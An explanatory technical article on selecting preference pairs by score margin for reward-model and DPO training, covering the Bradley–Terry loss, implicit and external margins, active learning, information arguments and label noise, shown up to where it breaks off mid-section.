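# Choosing preference pairs by small score margins: near-tied training pairs and what they do to a model's decision boundary

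## Preference pairs, score margins and the rules for choosing pairs

A large language model first learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to reproduce example responses, and preference training adjusts it further using preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Developers usually either train a reward model on the pairs to give responses numerical scores, then use those scores to train the language model through reinforcement learning, or train the language model on the pairs directly, most often by direct preference optimisation (DPO).

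When responses have scores, a developer can pair the best with the worst, so that the difference is plain, or pair two responses with close scores. The score margin of a pair is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and a near-tied pair has a margin that is small but not zero. Training on near-tied pairs may teach a model more about the boundary between better and worse responses, but their labels are also more likely to be wrong. Published results on near-tied pairs conflict, largely because researchers use "margin" for differences in scores from different scorers.

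### How developers make a preference pair

To build a preference pair, a developer usually samples several responses to one prompt, has a scorer rate each one, and marks a higher-scoring response as chosen and a lower-scoring one as rejected. The scorer may be a human annotator, an LLM judge (a language model with grading instructions) or an existing reward model. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, note that the public datasets have little in common beyond the prompt, the two responses and the label. They range from about 10,000 to 300,000 examples, and some contain responses written by people while others contain responses written by language models.

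Where the responses come from affects how far apart they are. In one type of dataset described in *DCRM* (2025), the developer follows the original DPO work by sampling both responses from the model about to be trained, and a reward model labels the pair. Other datasets take the two responses from different models or different human writers. Some developers mark the "stronger" model's response as chosen. Such a pair has no score margin in the strict sense, because nobody scored the individual responses.

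A set of *n* responses gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the number of pairs grows quickly as responses are added. *DharmaOCR* (2026), a project on reading text from images, generated five responses per item and formed all ten pairs, giving 237,260 candidates before filtering. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), Xiao, Ye and colleagues took seven points along the distribution of rewards and built all 21 pairs. Few developers train on every possible pair, so most need a rule for choosing which ones to use.

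### From a comparison to a loss

Reward models and DPO both rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a model of pairwise contests from 1952. It supposes that each response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

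The logistic function σ turns any number, here the difference between two rewards, into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a difference of 0.5 gives about 0.62, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88. Adding the same amount to both rewards does not change the probability. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) praises the model for leading to a simple loss, but does not claim that it captures every reason people's preferences vary.

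To train a reward model with parameters φ, a developer makes the observed labels as probable as possible. With *y*<sub>w</sub> for the chosen response and *y*<sub>l</sub> for the rejected one, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This loss is logistic regression on reward differences, and it does not include the ratings that produced the labels. A pair rated 9.0 against 7.0 enters the loss in the same form as a pair rated 7.5 against 7.0, as one winner and one loser. Under the plain loss, the size of the rating gap can therefore influence training only through the developer's choice of which pairs to include.

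DPO does away with the separate reward model. The derivation, which Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, set out in a few lines, starts from the standard aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): maximise expected reward, with a penalty of strength β that keeps the trained model π<sub>θ</sub> close to a reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, normally the SFT model. This problem has an exact solution π\*, and solving it for the reward gives

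$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here π(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the whole response given the prompt. The term *Z*(*x*) is awkward to compute, but it depends on the prompt alone, and both responses in a pair share a prompt, so it cancels in the difference. Putting what remains into the Bradley–Terry loss gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

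### Whose score defines the margin

An external margin comes from a scorer outside the model in training. If that scorer gives the chosen response *s*<sub>w</sub> and the rejected response *s*<sub>l</sub>, then

$$m_{\text{ext}} = s_w - s_l$$

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, measure a pair's difficulty by this margin, using existing language-model ratings. They treat pairs with smaller margins as harder. The margin is a fixed property of the dataset, and it cannot be negative if the developer always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen.

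An implicit margin comes from a DPO model's own probabilities. It is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss, written here with differences of log-probabilities:

$$m_{\text{imp}} = \beta\Big[\big(\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big) - \big(\log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose β is 0.1. The chosen response has a log-probability of −50 under the reference model and −45 under the trained model, and the rejected response has log-probabilities of −48 and −49, respectively. The implicit margin is 0.1 × (5 − (−1)) = 0.6. The margin depends on the model and how far it has been trained, and it is negative whenever the model's implicit reward is higher for the rejected response.

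At the first step of DPO, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every pair has an implicit margin of zero (*Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, 2026). A developer who wants to sort pairs by implicit margin therefore needs a model that has already gone through preference training. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) rank the dataset using an aligned model and its checkpoint from before alignment, then train a different model on the pairs they select. They keep the pairs with the lowest signed gap, not the lowest absolute gap, so their selection can include pairs that are not near ties because the selecting model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one.

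A third quantity that sometimes goes by similar names is the difference between two responses' log-probabilities under the reference model alone, each divided by the response's length. *Clear Preferences Leave Traces* (2025) calculates this difference without a grader and keeps pairs where it is at least a threshold. The rule uses the absolute difference, so a pair can pass whether the preferred response is more or less probable than the other.

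### The decision boundary when the input is a pair

A classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs has a decision boundary between the images it labels as cats and those it labels as dogs. For preferences, the input is a pair of responses to one prompt, and the two classes are "the first is better" and "the second is better". The boundary is the set of pairs in which the model assigns both responses the same reward, so the Bradley–Terry probability is exactly 0.5. Shen and colleagues point out that accuracy, the usual measure for a reward model, counts a pair as correct if the chosen response's probability exceeds 0.5, however slightly.

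*Smaller Models, Better Rejects* covers the case where the reward is a weighted sum of features of the response, which is the easiest case to picture geometrically. If φ(*x*, *y*) is the list of features and δ is the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, then each pair is a single point, δ, and its implicit margin is β *v*·δ, where *v* holds the learned weights. The pairs with zero margin form a flat surface through the origin. Swapping the two responses turns δ into −δ, which moves the point to the opposite side of the surface. Training changes *v*, which tilts the surface.

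A pair with a small external margin, such as two responses that GPT-4 rates half a point apart, may still lie far from the decision boundary of the model in training, on either side of it. How often the external and implicit margins agree is an empirical question.

### Four responses and six pairs

Suppose an LLM judge rates four responses to one prompt: A gets 9.0, B gets 7.5, and C and D get 7.0 each. The table shows the six pairs and how four selection rules treat them. The threshold of 1.0 and the limits of the band are illustrative.

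| Pair | Score margin | Best against worst | Smallest non-zero margin | Margin of at least 1.0 | Margin from 1.0 to 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.5 | | | yes | yes |
| A over C | 2.0 | yes, or A over D | | yes | |
| A over D | 2.0 | yes, or A over C | | yes | |
| B over C | 0.5 | | yes, or B over D | | |
| B over D | 0.5 | | yes, or B over C | | |
| C and D | 0.0 | | | | |

Maximum-margin selection pairs the best response with the worst, so it picks A over C or A over D. Xiao and colleagues describe this as the conventional practice, and it is still in use. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers used gpt-oss-120b to score several candidate responses, then paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. For helpfulness data, they also required a top score above 6 and a gap of at least 2 points. For safety data, which they graded from 1 to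 5, they required a top score above 3 and a gap of at least 1. When several responses tied for the lowest score, they chose up to two of them at random as rejected responses. The example would pass their helpfulness test and could yield both A over C and A over D. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than one and a half times as long as the other, to stop the trained model from learning preferences based on length.

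Small-margin selection picks B over C or B over D, so a developer who kept only pairs with the smallest non-zero margin would never show the model A, the best of the four responses. Pairing the best response with the worst leaves out B.

A minimum-margin threshold of 1.0 keeps all three pairs that contain A. Developers often combine a threshold with other rules. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) required a minimum reward gap, took the four pairs with the largest gaps for each instruction, and used each response at most twice. In this example, the limit of two uses per response would remove one of A's three pairs.

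A middle band excludes the smallest and largest margins, and in the example it keeps only A over B. *AIR* (2025) recommends moderate margins like these. It also reports that pairs rated 9 against 7 trained better models than pairs rated 3 against 1, although the margin is the same. This limitation applies to every rule in the table, because a margin doesn't show whether the two responses are both good or both bad.

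Some papers do not favour any one size of score gap. *ToolRM* (2025), which presents a reward model for the use of software tools, balances its sample across the full range of differences in rule-based scores, from weak to strong. *DharmaOCR* sets no upper limit on the margin, despite known warnings about excessively large ones, on the judgement that a large gap between a very good response and a poor one carries useful signal.

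Few published pipelines explicitly choose the pair with the smallest non-zero score gap for each prompt. Among language-model pipelines, *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) comes close. Its first phase pairs the best reasoning strategy for a problem with each alternative, which gives large margins. Its second phase compares different executions of the same strategy and prioritizes pairs with a margin below 0.15 on the method's own utility scale.

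*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) describes a more careful variant of the rule, for a model that selects combinations of strategies to make web content more visible in AI-generated answers. The researchers measured each combination repeatedly and used the best one as the chosen item. The rejected item was the combination most similar to it that was still significantly worse under a statistical test, with ties broken in favour of the smallest significant difference. The test makes it less likely that the pair is labelled the wrong way round, but it requires repeated measurements, so a single rating from a judge is not enough.

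Qi and colleagues select pairs with small gaps directly, but they measure the gap by implicit margin and select across a whole dataset instead of within each prompt. Much of the other evidence about near-tied pairs comes from researchers who, like Pang and colleagues, sort an existing dataset by margin and train on the slices.

### Why a margin of zero is no use

Responses C and D both scored 7.0, so marking either one as chosen would be arbitrary. Such labels occur in practice. Guo and colleagues reproduce a pair from a widely used dataset in which two short answers about the dancer Ninette de Valois both correctly give her field as ballet and name her as founder of the Royal Ballet. GPT-4 gave each answer 8.5, but the dataset lists one as preferred and the other as dispreferred.

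DPO cannot represent a tie. If the model's implicit margin on a tied pair is zero, the gradient still has half its maximum weight, and the update pushes the two responses apart in the direction of the label. When the labels are random, these updates cancel on average and add noise. If the labels on tied pairs follow an incidental feature, such as length, the model can learn that feature.

Two responses may also tie because the judge uses too few distinct scores, not because they are equally good. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports that a judge grading responses from 0 to 100 used only about 20 distinct values, and 67% of the pairs within a prompt tied. The researchers then showed GPT-5 both responses at once and asked which was better. On 3,662 tied pairs where the study's reference standard favoured one response, GPT-5 picked a winner 97.9% of the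 time and reached 78.5% accuracy. A developer who wants to use tied pairs could therefore compare the responses directly. Without that step, it is sensible to leave tied pairs out, which is why small-margin selection uses the smallest margin *above zero*.

### Two opposite uses of "maximum margin"

In classical machine learning, a margin is the distance between a data point and the decision boundary. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes the support vector machine (SVM) as a classifier that maximises the minimum margin. Among all boundaries that separate the two classes, an SVM chooses the one farthest from the closest training points.

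Suppose one class has points at 1 and 4 on a number line, and the other has points at 6 and 12. The SVM puts its boundary at 5, a distance of 1 from both 4 and 6. Those two points are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. If the points at 1 and 12 are deleted, the boundary stays at 5. If 4 and 6 are deleted instead, it moves to 6.5, halfway between 1 and 12, and a new point at 6 would be put in the wrong class.

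Maximum-margin pair selection keeps the pairs whose scores are far apart and discards the close ones, whereas a maximum-margin classifier, such as an SVM, depends on the points closest to its boundary. The success of one method is therefore not an argument for the other.

The comparison with SVMs also has limits. Reward models and DPO use a logistic loss, so every pair has some influence on the result, and an external margin does not measure distance from the trained model's boundary. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) does apply the SVM idea directly to preferences. It scores responses against written grading criteria, fits a maximum-margin scorer to the judgements, and refines the criteria on "support pairs" close to the boundary.

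Chittepu and colleagues also discuss margins inside the loss function. The loss subtracts a term *m* from the reward difference before applying σ, so the model has to separate the two responses by a wider gap to reach the same loss. This changes how a model trains on a pair but doesn't affect which pairs the developer picks.

### The datasets and tests, and how common near ties are

Most experiments on this question use the UltraFeedback dataset. *iREPO* (2024) describes its "binarized" version, which has about 64,000 prompts from sources such as ShareGPT and TruthfulQA, each with a chosen response, a rejected response and a score for both. AlpacaEval 2 has an LLM judge compare a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for judges' tendency to favour longer answers. Arena-Hard uses more demanding prompts and reports a win rate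 against an older version of GPT-4. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one in areas such as chat, reasoning and safety. Win rates depend on the judge, so Pang and colleagues' figures, which come from GPT-4.1, are not directly comparable with figures from studies that used another judge.

Near ties make up a large part of UltraFeedback. Pang and colleagues report that of roughly 61,000 pairs, 7,387 have an external margin below 0.5, 18,653 a margin below 1, and 30,653 a margin below 1.5. They give half a point as the smallest step between scores, so a margin below 1.5 is a margin of 1 or less. On that reading, about half of the pairs differ by one point or less and about three in ten by less than one, although they state that about half differ by less than one.

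By the same arithmetic, the 7,387 pairs with margins below half a point are exact ties. They make up 12% of the dataset, which matches the 12.1% that Guo and colleagues report for the binarized set; they report 17.0% for the full UltraFeedback data. About 11,300 pairs, or 18%, have a margin of exactly half a point, the smallest non-zero margin available when selecting by these ratings. Each of those margins depends on a single step of the rater's scale.

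## The argument that near-tied pairs teach more

The case for near-tied pairs rests partly on older machine learning practices. A classifier can often learn its decision boundary from fewer labels if the labeled examples are the ones closest to the boundary, and a model learns little from examples it already separates easily. More recent papers add two mathematical arguments, one about the size of DPO's updates and one about how much a single comparison reveals, but both hold only under certain conditions. In most of this work, the margin comes from the model being trained or from another trained model, not from an outside rater.

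### Asking for labels near the boundary

Active learning is the study of which examples to label when labels are expensive. Its simplest rule, uncertainty sampling, is to label the examples on which the current classifier's probability is closest to 0.5. David Lewis worked on this approach for text classifiers in the mid-1990s, and Simon Tong and Daphne Koller adapted active learning to support vector machines in 2001. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) cites both.

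Suppose 1,000 points lie in order on a line, an unknown threshold separates them into two classes, and labels are never wrong. Labeling the middle point rules out half of the possible thresholds, so repeating this on the remaining range finds the right one in about ten labels. A label for a point whose class is already certain rules out nothing. Similarly, in the earlier SVM example with its boundary at 5, a new point at 5 would move the boundary whichever class it belonged to, while a new point at 0 with the expected class would leave it unchanged.

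For preference pairs, uncertainty sampling picks the pairs to which the current reward model gives nearly equal rewards. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, write the rule as a search for the largest entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the label is:

$$H(p) = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Here *p* is the model's probability that the first response wins, and *H* is largest at *p* = 0.5. They contrast this with a "maximum difference" rule, which picks the pairs that the reward model scores furthest apart. That rule better suits a developer who mainly wants to find very good responses.

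Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, apply the uncertainty argument to DPO. They sample eight responses to a prompt, compute the implicit margin of every pair, and send the pair with the smallest margin to the annotator, which in their experiments is a reward model. Their results partly support the idea that a small implicit margin indicates uncertainty. The model's own ranking agreed with the annotator about 54 to 55% of the time on the small-margin selections and 61 to 63% on the large-margin selections, so even a large implicit margin only weakly predicted the label.

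In this setting, the developer picks a pair before paying for its label. Someone who filters an already labeled dataset saves training time but no annotation cost. They also know which response won when they choose a pair, while the active learner does not, and this difference matters for the gradient argument below.

A method described as "uncertainty-based" does not necessarily choose near-tied pairs. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested one that first picks the prompts with the highest entropy and then, within those, the pairs with the *largest* absolute implicit margins. On models of up to 7 billion parameters, it had no consistent advantage over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per cycle. Because the method avoids near-tied pairs, this result is not evidence against them, but it does make random selection a baseline that any more complex rule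 ought to beat.

### A near tie and an unsettled pair

An estimated margin close to zero can mean two things. The model may have little evidence about the pair, or it may have a lot of evidence that the responses are almost equal. Plain uncertainty sampling treats both cases alike. Zhao and Jun separate them by putting a confidence interval around each estimated margin and choosing the pair with the largest value of

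$$\text{half-width of the interval} \;-\; |\text{estimated margin}|$$

Subtracting each pair's margin from its uncertainty gives a score of 0.1 for a margin of 0.1 ± 0.2 and 1.0 for a margin of 0.5 ± 1.5, so the second pair gets the next label even though its margin is larger. A pair with a margin of 3 ± 2 scores −1. Its interval is wide but lies entirely above zero, so the model already has the order right with high confidence.

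Their theoretical example shows how many labels this can save. It has *n* pairs, each testing a different feature, and every true margin is 1 except one, which is a small ε. A rule based only on interval width needs on the order of *n*/ε² labels to order every pair correctly, because it uses as many labels on each easy pair as on the hard one. Zhao and Jun's rule needs on the order of *n* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Zhao and Jun also report better label efficiency than existing methods on real preference datasets.

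Two features of this setup limit what it implies for a fixed dataset. First, the learner can collect repeated labels for the same pair, and must do so because halving ε quadruples the number of labels that pair needs. A fixed preference dataset usually has one label per pair. Second, the goal is to order *every* pair correctly. Zhao and Jun defend this goal on the grounds that a reward model should be able to distinguish the second-best response from the third-best as well as identify the best. If a developer will use the reward model only to pick the best of many responses, labels for near-tied pairs of mediocre responses are largely wasted.

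### Hard and semi-hard negatives

Metric learning trains a model to place similar items close together and different items far apart. In face recognition, a training example is often a triplet: an anchor photograph, a positive (another photograph of the same person) and a negative (a photograph of someone else). The triplet loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; D_{\text{pos}} - D_{\text{neg}} + \alpha\big)$$

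where *D*<sub>pos</sub> and *D*<sub>neg</sub> are the squared distances from the anchor to the positive and the negative, and α is the required gap between them. Most randomly chosen negatives are so far from the anchor that the loss is exactly zero, and those triplets change nothing. Hard-negative mining therefore searches for negatives that the model places close to the anchor.

Suppose the positive is at distance 0.5 and α is 0.2. A negative at 1.5 is easy, and its loss is zero. A negative at 0.3 is hard, because the model places it closer than the positive, and its loss is 0.4. A negative at 0.6 is "semi-hard", because the model places it farther away than the positive but by less than α, and its loss is 0.1. In 2015 Google researchers used semi-hard negatives to train FaceNet, a face-recognition system, after finding that the hardest negatives could make the model collapse early in training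 and give every photograph the same representation. A very hard negative may also be a labelling mistake, such as a second photograph of the same person under another name.

In DPO, a hard negative corresponds to a pair with a negative implicit margin, and a semi-hard negative corresponds to a pair with a small positive one. The semi-hard rule is therefore a partial precedent for choosing near-tied pairs, because it excludes the examples that the model currently gets wrong. It offers less support for selecting pairs by an external margin, because it uses the model's own distances, which change during training.

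### How the amount of data changes the best choice

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) found that the best examples to keep when shrinking a labelled dataset depend on how large it was initially. Their theory uses the perceptron, a simple linear classifier. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, a "probe" perceptron trains briefly on them, and the researchers measure each example's margin, which is how far it lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary. They then use the margins to choose a fraction of the examples and train a new perceptron on those.

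When examples were plentiful relative to the number of parameters, keeping those with the smallest margins gave a much lower test error than keeping a random selection. When examples were scarce, keeping the smallest margins was worse than random, and keeping the easiest examples worked better. Sorscher and colleagues explain that easy examples show roughly where the boundary is, while hard examples show its details, which are of little use to a model that hasn't yet learned the rough position. They saw the same switch when they trained ResNet18, an image network, on parts of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

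The advantage of hard examples also depends on what fraction of the dataset the developer keeps. If that fraction stays fixed as the dataset grows, the error at first falls exponentially but then returns to the slower rate seen with random data. To sustain the faster rate, the developer must keep a smaller fraction as the dataset grows.

It is hard to tell which side of this switch a preference dataset falls on. UltraFeedback has only 61,000 pairs, while a language model has billions of parameters, but the ratio of the two is a poor guide because the model has learned most of what it needs before preference training begins. The theory also assumes that the teacher labels even the closest examples correctly, whereas under the Bradley–Terry model, labels on near-tied pairs are close to coin flips.

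Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, give another reason for caution. They cite results in which random pruning beat most other methods when 30% or less of the data remained, and they argue from theory and experiments that methods that rank examples by a score fail in this range. Small-margin selection is one of these methods and often keeps very few pairs, although Qi and colleagues report gains from keeping 10%.

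### Does a near tie produce a larger update?

Qi and colleagues justify their method by the size of DPO's gradient. Write *z* for a pair's implicit margin, which already includes the factor β. The gradient of the DPO loss for that pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The factor σ(−*z*) acts as a weight on the pair:

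| Implicit margin *z* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight σ(−*z*) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

A pair that the model already separates by a wide margin hardly affects training, so that part of the argument holds. But the weight keeps rising as the margin *z* becomes negative, and it approaches 1. Qi and colleagues claim that it reaches its maximum at zero, although their own calculation a few lines later confirms that it keeps rising. They get a maximum at zero by ruling out negative margins, which they call undesirable because the model's preference is the reverse of the label. Their selection rule, however, ranks pairs by signed margin, so it follows the weight formula more closely than their description does, and it favours pairs where the model disagrees with the label over near-tied pairs.

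The claim about zero can still hold for a developer who has not yet seen the label. Suppose the model gives the first response a probability *p* of winning, and this probability is accurate. The pair gets a weight of 1 − *p* if the first response wins and *p* if it loses, so the expected weight is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This peaks at 0.5 for a tie and drops to 0.21 when the margin is 2 in either direction. The result supports picking near ties *before* annotation, as Yang and colleagues do, but not picking them from a dataset in which the winners are already known.

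A second problem is that *z* depends on the model in training. When training starts from the reference model, *z* is 0 for every pair, so every weight starts at one half. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* that, for pairs built from scores on a written rubric, the gap between the scores does not alter the weight at the first update. They train in several rounds and use the latest model as the new reference each time, so the weights return to one half at the start of every round. Yang and colleagues instead keep the original SFT model as the reference and continue from a model that has already been through DPO, so their weights already vary between pairs at the first step. In Qi and colleagues' method, a small margin under the selecting model does not guarantee a large weight under the model they train.

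The weights spread out during training. As the model learns to separate a pair, the pair's margin under the model grows and its weight falls, so DPO shifts weight away from easy pairs without any selection by the developer. A pair with a small external margin may keep a substantial weight for longer if the model is also slow to separate its responses.

The argument about weights leaves out the difference in square brackets, which is also part of the gradient. *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* works through the linear case, where this bracket is the difference between the features of the two responses, so the update is the weight multiplied by that difference. If the responses are nearly identical, the update is tiny even with a weight of one half. A large update is not necessarily useful, because random labels can produce large updates that cancel each other out.

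### How much one comparison reveals

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown quantity. With enough data, the variance of the best estimate is roughly one divided by the total information. Shen, Sun and Ton apply this to a reward that is a weighted sum of features, with weights *w*. If *d* is the first response's features minus the second's, the first response wins with probability *p* = σ(*w*·*d*).

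The derivation takes two steps. Let *h* be 1 if the first response wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of the label is *h* log *p* + (1 − *h*) log(1 − *p*), and its derivative with respect to the weights is (*h* − *p*)*d*. This derivative averages zero, and its covariance is the Fisher information:

$$I(d) = p(1-p)\,dd^{\top}$$

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance of the outcome, which is largest, at 0.25, when the pair is tied and shrinks as the result becomes predictable. The factor *dd*<sup>⊤</sup> grows with the square of the difference between the responses. A near tie always has close to the maximum variance, but the difference between its responses can be very small.

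With a single feature of weight 1, raising one factor lowers the other, because the only way to make the pair closer is to make the responses more alike. At *d* = 0.2 the information is 0.25 × 0.04, or about 0.01. At *d* = 2.4 it is about 0.44, and at *d* = 5 it falls to about 0.17. One comparison at 2.4 gives about as much information as 44 comparisons at 0.2. The information is highest at 2.4, where the better response wins about 92% of the time. A different weight would change the best *d* but not the 92%. The most informative comparison in this case is therefore far from a tie, and annotators usually, though not always, decide it the same way.

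This also undermines the entropy argument that Qi and colleagues offer alongside their gradient argument. They equate maximum uncertainty about the label with "maximum information content for learning". At *d* = 0 the label is a fair coin flip, so it has maximum entropy but provides no information about the weights. Some active-learning methods avoid this mistake by measuring the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, which excludes the randomness that would remain even if the parameters were known. Shen, Sun and Ton discuss one such family of methods, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement).

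### Why chess players learn most from close matches

Shen, Sun and Ton illustrate the value of non-obvious comparisons by noting that a chess match between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player's ability. The apparent conflict with the 92% result comes from a difference in structure. In chess, each player has a separate unknown rating, so the feature difference for a match between players *i* and *j* is always +1 for *i* and −1 for *j*, however good they are. The information from a match therefore varies only with *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when the players are evenly matched. A match that one player has a 99% chance of winning carries about one twenty-fifth as much information as an even match.

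A tie between two different players differs from a comparison of a player with himself. In the second case, the +1 and −1 cancel, and *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) notes that the comparison carries no information.

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) partly supports this argument. The paper studies comparative judgement, in which teachers rank essays by comparing two at a time, and its model gives each essay a separate unknown score. In simulations with low to moderate noise, choosing the pair with the most unpredictable outcome recovered the ranking best. At the highest noise levels, choosing pairs likely to spread the estimated scores further apart, relative to the remaining uncertainty, produced better rankings.

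A reward model computes rewards from features that responses share, rather than storing a separate rating for each response as a chess league does for each player. What it learns from a pair therefore depends on how the two responses differ.

### Near ties between responses that differ a lot

With two or more features, the responses in a pair can have close scores but different features. Suppose the features are accuracy and clarity, each with a true weight of 1. The table shows how much information each of three pairs gives about the weights in two directions. The "trade-off" direction, (1, −1)/√2, describes how much accuracy counts relative to clarity. The "overall" direction, (1, 1)/√2, describes how strongly the two together affect the choice.

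| Pair | Difference *d* | Reward difference | Chance that the first wins | Information on the trade-off | Information on the overall strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate but less clear | (2, −1.9) | 0.1 | 52% | 1.9 | 0.001 |
| More accurate and clearer | (2, 1.9) | 3.9 | 98% | 0.0001 | 0.15 |
| Almost identical | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 | 52% | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The pair that sets accuracy against clarity is nearly tied, and annotators' choices on it show far more about how they weigh the two than their choices on the lopsided pair. If they choose the more accurate response more often than the model predicted, they must care more about accuracy than its weights implied. When one response is both more accurate and clearer, they will choose it under almost any plausible weights, so their choice gives almost no information about the trade-off.

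The almost identical pair has the same reward difference as the pair that sets accuracy against clarity, 0.1, but provides about 1,500 times less information on the trade-off. Near ties can therefore teach a model much about how qualities trade off only when the responses differ substantially. The score margin doesn't show whether they do, because ratings of 7.5 and 7.0 might belong to a precise but difficult explanation and a clear but looser one, or to two copies of one explanation with a few words changed.

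The same point helps explain why hard examples did so well in the perceptron theory. Random inputs with many features nearly all have about the same length, so an input close to the boundary is still far from zero in directions other than the one that determines the teacher's label. In this way it resembles the pair that sets accuracy against clarity.

Lopsided pairs are still useful because they give more information about the overall strength of the preference. Shen, Sun and Ton favour D-optimal design, a rule from classical statistics that takes this into account. It selects the set of pairs whose summed information matrices have the largest determinant. The determinant is zero if every pair gives information about the same direction. Two copies of the accuracy-against-clarity pair would score zero, while that pair and the lopsided one together would score about 0.28. The rule uses the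 current reward model's estimate of *p* and takes the values in the network's last hidden layer as features.

They compared eight selection methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets. Three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters generated the responses, and existing reward models took the place of human annotators. D-optimal selection, with or without an adjustment for the pairs already labelled, outperformed both the near-tie (entropy) rule and the maximum-difference rule. Reward models trained on the pairs it selected ranked responses more accurately and chose better ones from sets of 500, and their results varied less during training. The margins were computed with the reward model from the previous round.

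When the researchers also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, every method became more efficient, and the near-tie rule improved the most. A plausible reason, based on the information formula, is that responses to different prompts are likely to differ in many more ways than two answers to the same prompt, so a rule that selects only for close scores is less likely to pick nearly identical pairs.

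## Label errors: what a small or large score gap says about true quality

The information argument relied on the assumption that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which people choose the better of two nearly tied responses only slightly more often than the worse one. Labels can also mislead because a scorer puts two responses in the wrong order. Even when the order is right, a pipeline that always marks the higher-scoring response as chosen records a slight preference as a certain one. Near-tied pairs are the most exposed to all of these problems, but the effects on training differ.

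Below, the "true gap" between two responses is the difference in Bradley–Terry reward that matches how often people prefer each one.

### Preferences that vary from person to person

People choose the worse response 45% of the time when the true gap in quality is 0.2, and about 5% of the time when it is 3.

People often disagree when they compare responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons that two crowdworkers and two experts each rated on a five-point scale. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the items, though this may include cases where only one of them declared a tie.

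If the Bradley–Terry model is right, labels on near-tied pairs are noisy but not biased. Suppose a dataset has 100 pairs with a true gap of 0.2, and people choose the better response in 55 of them. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability matches this share, which happens at a gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. The 45 "wrong" labels keep the learned gap small. If a developer deleted them as errors, the remaining labels would all agree, and the loss would keep falling as the learned gap grew.

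*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tests this kind of noise by sampling 300,000 labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities. Of these, 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels, which always favour the better response. The researchers found the same scaling trend with both sets, though it was slightly less regular with the noisy labels. Their theory predicts that more comparisons are needed for the trend to appear when labels are noisy.

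### How many judgements settle a near tie

A developer could ask many people about the same pair and use the majority's choice. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard estimate of how many judgements this takes. If a fraction *p* of people prefer one side and δ = *p* − 0.5, then a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detecting the preference needs about

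$$n \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

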